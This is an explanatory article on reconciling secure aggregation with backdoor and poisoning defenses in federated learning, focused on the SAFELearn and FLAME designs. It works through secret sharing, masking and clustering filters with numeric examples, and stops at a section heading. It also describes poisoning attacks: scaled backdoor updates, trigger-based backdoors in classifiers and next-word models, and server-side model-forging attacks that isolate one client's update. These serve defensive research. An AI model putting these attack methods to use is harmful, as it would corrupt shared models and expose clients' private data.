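# Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi on combining secure aggregation with poisoning defenses in federated learning

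## Why hiding client updates conflicts with inspecting them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate owners. The clients, which may be phones, hospitals or household devices, each train a copy of the model on their own data and send the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared model. Phone keyboards use the method to predict the next word, and researchers have applied it to medical imaging and to detecting intrusions on home networks. Although the raw data never leaves the client, the server can mine the trained result for information about that data, and a dishonest client can tamper with its result to corrupt the shared model. The standard remedy for the first problem is to hide each client's result from the server, which interferes with the standard remedy for the second, inspecting those results for tampering.

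Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi is a professor of computer science at the Technical University of Darmstadt and heads its System Security Lab, according to TU Darmstadt's page *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi*. Since 2021, he and various co-authors, including the Darmstadt cryptographer Thomas Schneider, have proposed several ways to combine secure aggregation with poisoning defenses.

### One training round and its two adversaries

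Training runs in rounds. At the start of round t the server, or aggregator, sends the current global model Gₜ₋₁ to n clients. Client i trains it on a local dataset Dᵢ and arrives at a local model Wᵢ, which is a long list of numbers, the model's parameters. The client then sends back either Wᵢ or the difference Wᵢ − Gₜ₋₁. Either one is a client update. The aggregator combines the updates, usually by federated averaging, which weights each client by the size of its dataset:

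Gₜ = (s₁W₁ + s₂W₂ + … + sₙWₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ), where sᵢ = |Dᵢ|

A client can lie about the size of its dataset to gain more weight in the average. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), a backdoor defense that Sadeghi co-authored, therefore uses the plain mean, Gₜ = (W₁ + … + Wₙ) / n. The aggregator needs only the sum of the updates and the number of clients to compute it.

The first adversary is the server. In an inference attack, the attacker tries to learn about a client's training data from its update or from the global model, which sometimes takes almost no effort. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a keyboard model that takes the last typed word as its input. Such a network usually has at least one parameter per vocabulary word, and training changes that parameter only if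 the client typed the word. Anyone who holds the update can therefore see which words the client recently typed by looking at which entries are nonzero. Recovering images takes more work. In a gradient inversion attack, the attacker invents an input, computes the update it would have produced, and adjusts the input until the computed update matches the observed one. In other attacks, the attacker tries to learn only whether a particular record was in the training set. The global model also leaks information, but Nguyen and colleagues treat the aggregator as a much stronger attacker than an outsider because it holds the individual updates and can link what it finds to a particular client.

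Every design that follows depends on how the server might misbehave. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it handles. A malicious server may depart from the protocol in any way, for instance by altering the model it sends out so that the updates leak more. Some designs split the aggregator's work between two servers and assume that these are non-colluding, meaning that they never pool what they hold. This assumption is not enforced mathematically. Chandran, Önen and Schneider (2026), in *FLiPD*, defend it on the grounds that independent organizations run the servers and that legal, contractual or reputational constraints keep them from conspiring.

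The second adversary is among the clients. In a poisoning attack, malicious clients send manipulated updates to change the global model. The simplest attacks just make the model worse. A backdoor is subtler because it makes the model give attacker-chosen answers on certain inputs, the trigger set, and behave normally on all others. A poisoned traffic-sign classifier might take a 30 km/h sign for an 80 km/h sign and read all other signs correctly. Main-task accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs the model gets right, hardly changes, so it doesn't reveal the attack. Backdoor accuracy, the share of trigger inputs that produce the attacker's chosen answer, can still be high. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) reached 50% backdoor accuracy on a word-prediction task by compromising 8 of 80,000 participants.

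### What secure aggregation hides, and from whom

Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the aggregator learn the sum or average of the client updates but not any individual update. In *SoK*, a survey of the cryptographic versions, Mansouri, Önen and colleagues (2023) note that the same idea is used for electronic voting and smart-meter readings.

In the basic scheme of Bonawitz and colleagues, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 7 and 2. The first and second agree on 40, the first and third on 15, and the second and third on 8. The first client sends 5 + 40 − 15 = 30, the second sends 7 − 40 + 8 = −25, and the third sends 2 + 15 − 8 = 9. The server adds these up and gets 14, the sum of the original values, because each mask is added once and subtracted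 once. The real protocol wraps the arithmetic around at a fixed limit, so that each masked value looks uniformly random. If a client drops out halfway, the masks it shared with the others no longer cancel. The surviving clients then help the server remove the leftover masks, but a server that lies about who dropped out could abuse that help. The required number of surviving clients therefore depends on how much they trust the server. It is more than half of all clients for an honest-but-curious server, two thirds if the server may lie about dropouts, and four fifths if it can also read the memory of some clients.

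Encrypted transport protects an update from eavesdroppers on the network, but the server decrypts the update on arrival and can then read it. Secure aggregation prevents the server from reading individual clients' updates.

Differential privacy is different again. A randomized procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in a single record and any set S of possible outputs,

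Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

With small ε and δ, the output barely depends on any one record. The usual method is to add random noise, which reduces accuracy. Secure aggregation adds no noise and does not limit what the sum reveals. In the keyboard example, it hides which client typed a rare word, but the sum still shows that someone did. *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) examines this remaining leak with an attack in which the server tries to tell, within a single round, which of two candidate updates a client submitted. Chandran and colleagues therefore hide the individual updates and also add noise to the aggregate.

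Bonawitz and colleagues consider only threats from the server and assume that clients follow the protocol. If that assumption fails, the masks help the attacker, because they hide a poisoned update exactly as they hide an honest one. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, the server can then neither notice an anomalous update nor trace it to the client that sent it.

### The conflict, premise by premise

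Laid out as an argument, the difficulty runs as follows.

1. A single client update can leak its client's data, so the server must not see it.
2. The usual backdoor filters compare single updates with one another.
3. A server that sees only the sum cannot compare them.

Hence the usual filters cannot run.

Researchers disagree about how badly a single update leaks. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes gradient inversion attacks that now extend to large batches of data, to leakage that builds up over many rounds, and to language models. *SPEAR++* (2025) improves one of these attacks but states that the conditions under which gradient inversion is a realistic threat are "poorly understood", because most leading attacks have no guarantees and recover the data only approximately.

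Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, are more skeptical. They assumed an attacker who already knows the labels, built a stronger attack than earlier ones, and tested it on modern image classifiers and three object detectors. The attack succeeded against only one detector, and only when clients trained it in a mode meant for making predictions. They conclude that reconstructing images "appears improbable" in modern set-ups, even from an update computed on a single image. This conclusion is limited to images, an honest-but-curious server, and an attacker without a learned model of what the client's data looks like. It doesn't apply to the typed-word leak, because an attacker can read the nonzero entries without reconstructing anything.

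The premise survives, then, in a weaker form: a server with single updates may be able to recover private data, and it takes a careful study of the particular model and training set-up to say how likely that is. The weaker form already has consequences. Valadi and colleagues recount a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information open to such attacks, and the project ended without an extension. (The authority's stance has since softened, provided that a project assesses its specific risks.)

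Poisoning defenses commonly inspect individual client updates. Krum, an early filter, computes the distance between every pair of updates, adds up each update's distances to its nearest neighbors, and keeps the update with the lowest total. FLAME measures the angle between updates. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, put both in a larger family of filters that use pairwise distances. The main alternative takes the median of each parameter across clients, which also requires the server to see every client's value. One exception is BaFFLe, in which clients test the aggregated model on their own data, so no one has to inspect individual updates. Nguyen and colleagues object that honest clients are unlikely to have examples of the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

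Operators have reason to use the filters because backdoor attacks keep improving. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a new attack against six defenses and report high success rates, with backdoors that last after the malicious clients have stopped contributing. Valadi and colleagues cite a re-evaluation by Shejwalkar and co-authors in which several well-known poisoning attacks did far less damage under realistic conditions. That is a reason to distrust headline success rates, but some attacks have needed so few clients that it is a poor reason to run without a defense.

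The third premise is a matter of arithmetic, and a small example tests it. Take four clients and a model with two parameters, and let each update be the difference from the last global model. In one round the clients send

(1,1), (1,1), (1,1), (1,1)

and in another they send

(2,1), (1,2), (2,2), (−1,−1).

Both sets sum to (4,4), though one client in the second set points the opposite way from the rest. FLAME compares updates by cosine distance, which for two updates a and b is 1 − (a·b) / (‖a‖‖b‖). The distance is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In the first round every distance is 0. In the second, the first three clients lie within 0.2 of one another, and the fourth is between 1.95 and 2 away from each of them. A filter with access to the updates would drop the fourth client and move the global model by (5/3, 5/3). An aggregator that receives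 only the sum has the same input in both rounds, so any calculation it performs gives the same result in both. With n clients and p parameters, the updates contain np numbers, but their sum contains only p.

However, the fourth client may be honest and have unusual data, which is why Bagdasaryan and colleagues doubted that such filters would work well even on visible updates. Both rounds also produce the same global model, so any harm present after one is present after the other. An aggregator could in principle test the model for that harm, but to find a backdoor it would need the trigger.

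The premise also assumes that the server sees only the sum of all the updates. *SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021), a system from the Stevens Institute of Technology, puts clients into random subgroups and lets the server see each subgroup's sum. If the second round pairs (2,1) with (−1,−1) and (1,2) with (2,2), the server sees (1,0) and (3,4), which have a cosine distance of 0.4. The same pairing in the first round gives a distance of 0. The server recovers some of the evidence, but each client's update is now summed with one other update instead of three, which gives it less privacy.

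### Where the argument gives way

Sadeghi and his co-authors present the conflict as a dilemma. *FLGUARD* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), the draft that became FLAME, calls the challenge "dilemmatic" in its abstract because defeating backdoors requires analyzing the updates, while protection against inference attacks prohibits access to them. *FLAIRS* (Li, Rieger and colleagues, 2023) also says that mitigating both types of attack "poses a dilemma".

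The three premises show that an aggregator cannot run the usual filters if it has only the sum. They do not establish a strict dilemma, with no third option, because hiding an update from the server does not rule out all computation on it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already noted this gap in 2018, writing that detecting anomalous updates is provably impossible "unless the secure aggregation protocol incorporates anomaly detection into aggregation". They called doing so securely and efficiently a difficult open problem.

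A filter can work without exposing the updates because it has little to report. In the four-client example, it needs all eight numbers as input, but it can output just a list of the three accepted clients or the filtered average (5/3, 5/3). The list still reveals that the fourth client's data is unusual or its owner dishonest, and in the protocol of Chandran and colleagues the servers never learn which updates passed. The Darmstadt papers avoid the conflict in two ways. *SAFELearn* (Fereidooni, Marchal and colleagues, 2021) and the private version of FLAME compute on updates that stay hidden from the servers, while FLAIRS inspects the updates inside protected hardware that the server's operator cannot read.

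## SAFELearn: averaging updates that no server can read

SAFELearn is the simplest of the Darmstadt designs. It performs secure aggregation but does not filter out poisoned updates. Sadeghi, Schneider and nine co-authors presented it in May 2021 at a workshop of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They objected that earlier secure aggregation protocols needed too much computation and too many messages. Fereidooni and colleagues therefore wanted a protocol with two rounds of communication per training iteration and no expensive cryptography on the clients. It also had to tolerate clients that drop out and to work without a trusted third party. (SAFELearn is a different system from SAFELearning, the Stevens design with random subgroups.)

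The design is a template in which clients send their updates in a hidden form, the server side adds them up in that form, and the participants open only the result. The updates can be hidden with secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which several servers compute on data that none of them can read, or with fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which lets a single server compute on encrypted data.

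### Splitting an update into shares

Fereidooni and colleagues built the template with two servers, using secure two-party computation (STPC). Each client hides its update through additive secret sharing. It splits each number in the update into two random-looking parts that add up to that number, and sends one part to each server.

Three clients, for example, hold the values 5, 7 and 12, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 99. The first client sends server A a random number, say 83. It sends server B 22, because 83 + 22 = 105, which wraps around to 5. The other clients split their values the same way.

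| | Value | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 5 | 83 | 22 |
| Client 2 | 7 | 40 | 67 |
| Client 3 | 12 | 61 | 51 |
| Total modulo 100 | 24 | 84 | 40 |

Server A can't infer anything about the client's value from the 83, because every possible value matches exactly one share at server B, and all of those shares are equally likely. The same is true of server B and its 22. Each server adds up its own column, and the two totals combine to 84 + 40 = 124, which wraps around to 24. Dividing by three gives the average, 8.

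In symbols, client i splits xᵢ into aᵢ + bᵢ, and

x₁ + … + xₙ = (a₁ + … + aₙ) + (b₁ + … + bₙ) (mod m)

Server A can compute the first bracket alone, and server B can do the same with the second. The servers exchange no data until each has a finished total, however many clients take part, which makes the scheme fast. Multiplication is harder because the product of two hidden values contains terms that mix A's shares with B's.

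A real update is a long list of fractions, some of them negative, so a client first has to convert them to whole numbers. It can multiply each parameter by a fixed factor and round the result, which loses a little precision. The upper part of the range represents negative numbers, so 97 can stand for −3 modulo 100. The modulus has to be larger than any sum that might occur, or the result wraps around and is wrong. Implementations often use 2⁶⁴, which suits ordinary processors.

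In the first round of communication, clients upload their shares, and in the second they download the new global model. The servers can combine their totals and send out the average, or they can send both totals to each client, which does the last addition itself.

Dropouts are easy to handle. If the third client disappears before sending its shares, both servers leave it out and divide by two. But the servers have to agree on which clients to include. If server A counts the third client and server B doesn't, their totals are 84 and 89, which combine to 73, a meaningless number.

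"No trusted third party" means nobody has to hand out keys before training starts. The clients must still trust the two servers not to collude, because the servers could recover the 5 by combining the 83 and the 22.

### The encrypted variant and the benchmark

With FHE, the clients encrypt their updates and one server adds up the ciphertexts, so no second server is needed. But a server that holds the decryption key can decrypt each client's update. If the clients all hold the same key instead, any one of them can expose the others' updates by passing it to the server. Encryption is also more demanding than splitting updates into shares. In their survey, Mansouri and colleagues note that additively homomorphic schemes, which are simpler than FHE and can only add, produce large ciphertexts and put a significant load on each client. The promise of a light load on clients therefore fits the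 secret-sharing variant better, which is the one Fereidooni and colleagues implemented and timed.

SAFELearn's implementation aggregated 500 models, each with more than 300,000 parameters, in less than half a second. Each server has to add up about 150 million shares. At 64 bits per share, it would first have to receive 1.2 gigabytes from the clients, so upload time may well matter more than aggregation time. The models were also small, and the work grows in proportion to the number of parameters. At the same rate, aggregating models with three billion parameters from 500 clients would take well over an hour per round.

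Mansouri and colleagues call secret sharing in general impractical for long vectors, because every share is as long as the original input. They estimate the overhead per client as the number of users times the length of the update. That estimate fits a protocol in which each client sends a share to every other client. In SAFELearn, each client makes two shares however many clients take part, so its upload is about twice as large as an unprotected one.

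### Pairwise masking compared

The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues needs only one server because its pairwise masks cancel in the sum. The full 2017 version has to produce these masks efficiently and remove them when clients drop out, which creates its overhead. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) describes the three tools the protocol uses. With Diffie-Hellman key agreement, two clients exchange public keys and each computes the same secret number, from which both generate the same mask. Shamir's secret sharing splits a secret so that a set number of parts can rebuild it but fewer reveal nothing. Authenticated encryption protects messages between clients from eavesdropping and tampering.

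Client i sends

yᵢ = xᵢ + PRG(bᵢ) + Σⱼ﹥ᵢ PRG(sᵢⱼ) − Σⱼ﹤ᵢ PRG(sᵢⱼ)

where sᵢⱼ is the secret it shares with client j, bᵢ is a seed of its own, and PRG is a generator that stretches a seed into a mask as long as the update. The mask from bᵢ covers the case of a client that is merely slow. The server, thinking the client has dropped out, collects what it needs to cancel the client's pairwise masks, and then the update arrives after all. Without the extra mask the server could read it.

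Every client splits both its private key and its seed among the others. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) describes how, at the end, the server asks the surviving clients for shares of the dropped clients' keys and of the survivors' seeds. The server must never get both the key and the seed of the same client, because it could then remove all of that client's masks.

With 500 clients, each runs 499 key agreements, making 124,750 pairs in all. Mansouri and colleagues point out that the clients must repeat this set-up every round, since a mask is safe to use only once. A client also has to stay reachable while it publishes its keys, distributes shares, sends the masked update and helps with the unmasking, whereas in SAFELearn it uploads two shares and can leave.

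SAFELearn's drawback is that it needs a second server, whose operator must not collude with the first. Masking avoids this requirement, but it needs enough honest clients and a trustworthy directory of public keys, without which the server could pose as other clients. A group of hospitals can probably find two institutions to run SAFELearn's servers. A company that trains a keyboard model on its own customers' phones would need an outside operator, which would have no reason to help.

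### What a sum can still give away

Both protocols hide the individual updates and compute their sum correctly, but a malicious server can make that sum equal a single client's update. Pasquini and co-authors published this attack in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2022). As Mansouri and colleagues summarize it, the server sends its target the proper global model and sends everyone else a forged one, chosen so that training on it produces updates of zero. In the running example, the target reports 5 and the other two clients report 0, so the sum is the target's update, 5, and the server learns it even though the protocol has worked as designed.

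Such a forged model is easy to make for many neural networks, because their units commonly output zero whenever their input is negative. If the server sets the parameters so that the input is always negative, small changes to most of the weights don't affect the output, so training leaves those weights unchanged. The difference between the local model and the model the client received is then zero almost everywhere. Sending whole models instead of differences is no safer, because the server can subtract the model it sent.

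*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022), a paper on adding noise as a further protection, reports the attackers' wider claims that the attack works on any secure aggregation protocol, that the assumptions behind MPC do not suit federated learning, and that secure aggregation therefore gives a false sense of security. The first claim is right about any protocol that protects only the addition and lets the server choose what each client trains. The second is more doubtful. Gehlhar, Marx and colleagues (2023), in *SAFEFL*, a framework from Schneider's group for testing private aggregation, reply that computation spread over several servers is already in real-world use. They chose several servers because of the attacks on single aggregators.

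A second server is not enough by itself, though, because additive shares keep a number secret but do not protect it from alteration. Suppose each client should receive 84 from server A and 40 from server B and add them up. Server A, which knows the correct result, sends 84 to the first client but 60 to the other two. The first client gets the correct 24, while the others compute 60 + 40 = 100, which wraps around to 0. The clients now hold different models, even though server B did nothing wrong.

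The countermeasure is to make sure that all clients train the same model. They can compare hashes of their models, short fingerprints that change if any parameter changes, and refuse to send anything if the hashes differ. In a masking protocol, the clients can also use the hash to generate their masks. If two clients have different models, their masks don't cancel and the server receives noise. With two servers, an honest server B could send every client the hash of the combined model. These checks prove that everyone has the same model, but not that it is the true average.

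MPC protocols that detect cheating servers go further, at a price. Gehlhar and colleagues measured it for plain averaging over 50 training iterations, on 16-core machines joined by a 10-gigabit network:

| Servers | Assumption about them | Data exchanged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | honest-but-curious | 82 GB | 0.38 hours |
| 2 | one may be malicious | 1,216 GB | 3.56 hours |
| 3 | honest-but-curious, no two collude | 0.98 GB | 0.12 hours |
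| 3 | one may be malicious | 3.87 GB | 0.33 hours |

The general-purpose software behind these figures sends far more data than addition alone needs, so they don't show how fast SAFELearn itself is, but their ratios are more useful. With two servers, protecting against a server that cheats multiplies the data by 15 and the time by 9. With a third server and an honest majority, the protected version uses fewer resources than the unprotected two-server version, but any two of the three servers can break the privacy by colluding.

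Secure aggregation protects each round separately, and *The Federation Strikes Back* notes that the guarantee does not extend to attacks across several rounds. Mansouri and colleagues describe an observation by So and co-authors that, late in training, a client's model hardly changes from one round to the next. If the three clients sum to 24 in one round and the third is absent in the next, the sum drops to about 12, and the difference is roughly the absent client's value. An honest-but-curious server can do this subtraction with sums it is entitled to see, and tolerance of dropouts, one of SAFELearn's aims, does not prevent it.

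### The poisoned update goes into the average

SAFELearn treats a poisoned update like any other. Suppose the third client sends 72 instead of 12, split into 61 and 11. Server A still sees 61. Server B sees 11 instead of 51, but it learns no more from one than from the other because both look random. The average rises from 8 to 28.

An attacker can also scale the manipulation so that averaging doesn't dilute it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Privacy and Security of Federated Learning* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023), lecture slides that Sadeghi co-authored, gives the formula W* = γ(W − G) + G for the model the attacker submits, where G is the global model, W the poisoned local model and γ a scaling factor. If γ equals the number of clients, dividing by that number cancels it, and the attacker's whole change enters the new global model.

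Gehlhar and colleagues tested how much malicious clients can damage a model trained with plain averaging. They trained a simple classifier to recognize human activities from smartphone data, with 30 clients, six of them malicious. Without an attack, its accuracy was 0.97. Accuracy fell to 0.74 when the malicious clients swapped the labels in their training data, and to 0.69 under an attack that tailors the updates to a particular defense. With a scaled backdoor it was 0.95, but a backdoor can succeed without lowering accuracy much. These tests used visible updates. SAFELearn would do no better, because it would output the same averages, apart from rounding.

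Their comparison of earlier systems lists SAFELearn as private, efficient and requiring no interaction between clients, but not as resistant to poisoning or malicious servers. Schneider and Hossein Yalame, who co-wrote SAFELearn, also worked on the comparison, so it is unlikely to be biased against the system. The comparison does list the masking protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues as resistant to malicious servers, although the paper containing the comparison warns that a malicious central aggregator can defeat secure aggregation. These claims are compatible because the protocol can withstand a server that cheats during the addition but still be defeated by one that sends out forged models.

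Fereidooni and colleagues designed SAFELearn to counter inference attacks, and slides by Rieger and colleagues also list it as a defense against privacy attacks. In his doctoral thesis, *Advancing MPC*, Yalame (2024) describes a scheme by Liu and co-authors as the only existing one that addressed both poisoning and inference attacks. He and two colleagues found vulnerabilities in that scheme. Yalame offers FLAME as the replacement, whose backdoor filter runs on shares held by two servers.

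## Private FLAME: filtering backdoors on hidden updates

FLAME has a plain and a private version, and the private one was more prominent at first. In January 2021, Nguyen and colleagues posted a draft titled *FLGUARD: Secure and Private Federated Learning*, and its abstract called the private version "practical". When they presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2022, the title and abstract mentioned only backdoors, and the paper treated hiding the updates from the server as an "orthogonal aspect".

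### Filtering, clipping and noise

In plain FLAME, the aggregator can see the updates. It first computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates and passes the distances to HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups of points and labels the rest as outliers. HDBSCAN links the points in a tree with the smallest possible total distance, merges them into groups starting from the shortest links, and picks the group with the most even density. For n clients, FLAME sets the minimum cluster size to n/2 + 1, so there can be only one cluster and it must contain a majority. The aggregator drops every update outside that cluster.

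Some earlier defenses always split the updates into two groups and dropped the smaller one, so they discarded honest updates even when nobody was attacking. An attacker could also evade them by having some of its clients send random decoys. The decoys then formed the smaller group, and the defense kept the poisoned updates along with the honest ones.

Nguyen and colleagues chose cosine distance because an attacker who scales up an update does not change its direction. This holds if the update is the local model minus the last global model. But FLAME's pseudocode compares whole local models, and scaling the update can change their direction. Li and colleagues' hardware version subtracts the global model before comparing.

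Clipping limits the length of an update. The aggregator measures how far each local model, including those the filter rejected, lies from the last global model and takes the median of these distances, S. It then shrinks every accepted update longer than S to length S. If five clients have distances of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0, S is 1.1. If the last update passed the filter, the aggregator multiplies it by 1.1/4.0 = 0.275. S would still be 1.1 if the last client's distance were 400. As long as most clients are honest, attackers cannot push the median outside the range of honest distances.

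A fixed limit works less well because honest updates shrink as training goes on. In tests on network traffic from household devices, a limit of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy to 0. A limit of 10 failed to stop the backdoor when at least 35% of the attackers' training data was poisoned.

Finally, the aggregator averages the L accepted updates and adds Gaussian noise to every parameter, with standard deviation σ = λS. With λ = 0.01, the example gives σ = 0.011. If eₗ is the distance of accepted model Wₗ from the last global model G, the new global model is

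G* = G + (1/L) · Σₗ min(1, S/eₗ) · (Wₗ − G) + N(0, σ²)

The noise is meant to remove what remains of a backdoor after filtering and clipping. Nguyen and colleagues used the traffic data, with 40 malicious clients out of 100, to test how much noise they needed. Noise alone reduced backdoor accuracy to 0 only at σ = 0.10, which also reduced main-task accuracy to 54.2%. After filtering and clipping, σ = 0.01 was enough, and main-task accuracy stayed at 100%.

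### How well the defense held up

Nguyen and colleagues tested plain FLAME against the leading attacks of the time. In constrain-and-scale, the attacker trains the poisoned model to stay close to a normal one and then scales it up. A distributed backdoor splits the trigger among several clients, and an edge-case attack uses rare inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have. The PGD attack keeps the poisoned model within a set distance of the global model. All figures are percentages.

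| Attack | Data | Backdoor accuracy, no defense | With FLAME | Main-task accuracy, no defense | With FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | Reddit (next word) | 100 | 0 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| Constrain-and-scale | CIFAR-10 (images) | 81.9 | 0 | 89.8 | 91.9 |
| Constrain-and-scale | Device traffic | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Distributed backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 3.2 | 57.4 | 76.2 |
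| Edge-case | CIFAR-10 | 42.8 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 79.3 |
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 56.1 | 0.5 | 68.8 | 65.1 |

These are strong results, but Nguyen and colleagues overstate them when they write that main-task accuracy drops by less than 0.4% "in all experiments". It fell by 5 percentage points under the edge-case attack and by 3.7 under PGD.

The filter also rejects many honest clients. On the Reddit data, every accepted update was honest, but only 22.2% of the rejected ones were poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the filter both rejected honest updates and accepted poisoned ones. About one in seven accepted updates was poisoned, leaving clipping and noise to counter them.

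In a harder test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each of them poisoned a random 5 to 20% of its data, which left no clear gap between honest and poisoned updates. About two thirds of the updates that passed the filter were poisoned, and filtering alone left backdoor accuracy at 100%. Adding clipping and noise reduced backdoor accuracy to 0%. Nguyen and colleagues explain that keeping poisoned updates close to honest ones also makes the poisoned updates less effective.

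FLAME needs an honest majority in every round. If more than half of the clients in a round are malicious, they form the majority cluster, and the filter keeps mostly poisoned updates. An honest majority among all clients may therefore not be enough. If 40% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients at random, about one round in six will have a malicious majority. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of participants from 60 to 90, but they drew them from a pool of 100 clients with 25 malicious ones, so every round had an honest majority.

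Two later papers claimed their attacks could get past FLAME. Xu and co-authors, who attacked the training of graph neural networks, had tested only FLAME's clustering step, without clipping or noise, and revised their claim after Nguyen and colleagues contacted them. The other attack, 3DFed, came from a different group in 2023. Nguyen and colleagues reran it with its developers' code and report that FLAME stopped it on every dataset, contrary to the published results. Their reply to Xu and co-authors is convincing because Xu and co-authors accepted it, but the 3DFed dispute is harder to settle because each side tested its own method and found that it works.

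*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks in federated learning, describes major inconsistencies in researchers' threat models and settings, citing 3DFed and the distributed backdoor as examples. The results in the table come from attacks published before FLAME, so they don't show how well FLAME would defend against the attacks of 2025 and 2026.

### What the noise theorem proves

Nguyen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the noise. They take the definition of differential privacy and let one dataset be clean and the other poisoned. If training on either gives almost the same distribution of models, the poison cannot have had much effect. They then use the standard formula for the noise:

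λ = (1/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

A second theorem states that updates with unusual directions or lengths need more noise, which would explain why filtering and clipping reduce the amount required. The proof covers only linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. For neural networks, Nguyen and colleagues rely on experiments.

The bigger problem is that ε is so large. They set it to 395 for device traffic, 3,705 for images and 4,191 for word prediction, while useful privacy guarantees usually have an ε in the single digits. Even at 395, the definition lets the probability of an outcome differ between the two datasets by a factor of e³⁹⁵, or about 10¹⁷¹, so it guarantees practically no privacy. The textbook proof of the noise formula also covers only ε below 1.

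The noise therefore gives clients no meaningful confidentiality, so private FLAME relies entirely on secure two-party computation for it. The small amount of noise also weakens the argument about backdoors. For images and words, λ is 0.001, so the noise typically moves the model by a thousandth of S in any given direction, while a single clipped update among 100 can move it by a hundredth of S. In a linear model, the noise would not mask even one poisoned update that had passed the filter, so the case for FLAME depends on its experiments.

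### Running the filter on shares

In private FLAME, clients send additive shares of their updates to two non-colluding servers, as in SAFELearn. Each server can add shares on its own, but computing a cosine distance requires multiplying two updates parameter by parameter, and the servers must cooperate to multiply shares.

A common method uses a multiplication triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. Each server holds a share of each number, but neither knows the numbers. Suppose the servers want to multiply the values of the first two clients in the SAFELearn example, x = 5 and y = 7, again modulo 100.

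| | Share at server A | Share at server B | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 83 | 22 | 5 |
| y | 40 | 67 | 7 |
| a | 70 | 42 | 12 |
| b | 31 | 78 | 9 |
| c = ab | 55 | 53 | 8 |

The servers subtract their shares of a from those of x and their shares of b from those of y. They exchange the results and learn d = x − a = 93 and e = y − b = 98. These reveal nothing about x and y because a and b are random. Since x = d + a and y = e + b,

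xy = de + db + ea + c

Server A computes 93·98 + 93·31 + 98·70 + 55, which is 12 modulo 100. Server B leaves out the first term and computes 93·78 + 98·42 + 53, which is 23. The two results are shares of 12 + 23 = 35, the correct product. Every multiplication needs a fresh triple, because reusing *a* would reveal the difference between two hidden values. The servers can prepare the triples before the updates arrive, but doing so takes far more work than the multiplication.

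Clustering and clipping also require comparisons, for instance to find the median, and arithmetic shares are poorly suited to comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues used ABY, a software framework that Schneider co-developed and that is named after three kinds of sharing. Arithmetic shares handle sums and products. Boolean shares split a number bit by bit and suit logical operations. In Yao's method, one server encrypts a circuit of logic gates and the other evaluates it without seeing the values inside. ABY converts between the three, so each step can use the most efficient one.

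Building HDBSCAN's tree this way takes a lot of computation. Nguyen and colleagues replaced it with DBSCAN, a simpler algorithm that counts how many points lie within a fixed radius of each point, and used a binary search to choose the radius. The substitution barely affected accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 it helped private FLAME remove all the poisoned models, whereas plain FLAME had missed some.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the new global model as the result of the joint computation, so the distances, the median and the list of accepted clients should stay hidden from both servers. The researchers list distance calculation, clustering, clipping and aggregation as the steps they built for two-party computation, but they don't list adding noise. If a server adds the noise after the average is revealed, it sees the average without noise.

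### Six hours for one round

Nguyen and colleagues ran private FLAME on two servers with 128 GB of memory each, joined by a fast local network. One training round took 22,082 seconds, or just over six hours, for 100 clients and the word-prediction model of about 20 million parameters. For 50 CIFAR-10 models, Li and colleagues report 766.1 seconds with two-party computation, almost 300 times the 2.6 seconds without it.

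Most of this cost probably comes from comparing every pair of updates. With n clients there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair takes one multiplication per parameter:

- Word prediction: 4,950 pairs × 20 million parameters ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁰ multiplications
- CIFAR-10: 1,225 pairs × 2.7 million parameters ≈ 3.3 × 10⁹ multiplications

The first number is 30 times the second, and the first runtime is 29 times the second. SAFELearn avoids this growth because its servers only add up the clients' updates. At the same speed, a private FLAME round with 1,000 clients instead of 100 would take almost 26 days.

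Nguyen and colleagues consider six hours per round acceptable because phones are not always online, so the server has to wait for updates anyway and can compute in the meantime. They add that provable privacy may persuade more people to take part and provide more data. The first argument is somewhat reasonable for a service that trains one round overnight, but 1,000 rounds at this speed would take more than eight months. The second is a guess about users that they did not test. Li and colleagues, three of whom also worked on FLAME, later called such implementations "highly impractical". They had a reason to stress the drawbacks because they were proposing a faster alternative, but the runtimes support their claim for large models.

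### Servers that do not follow the protocol

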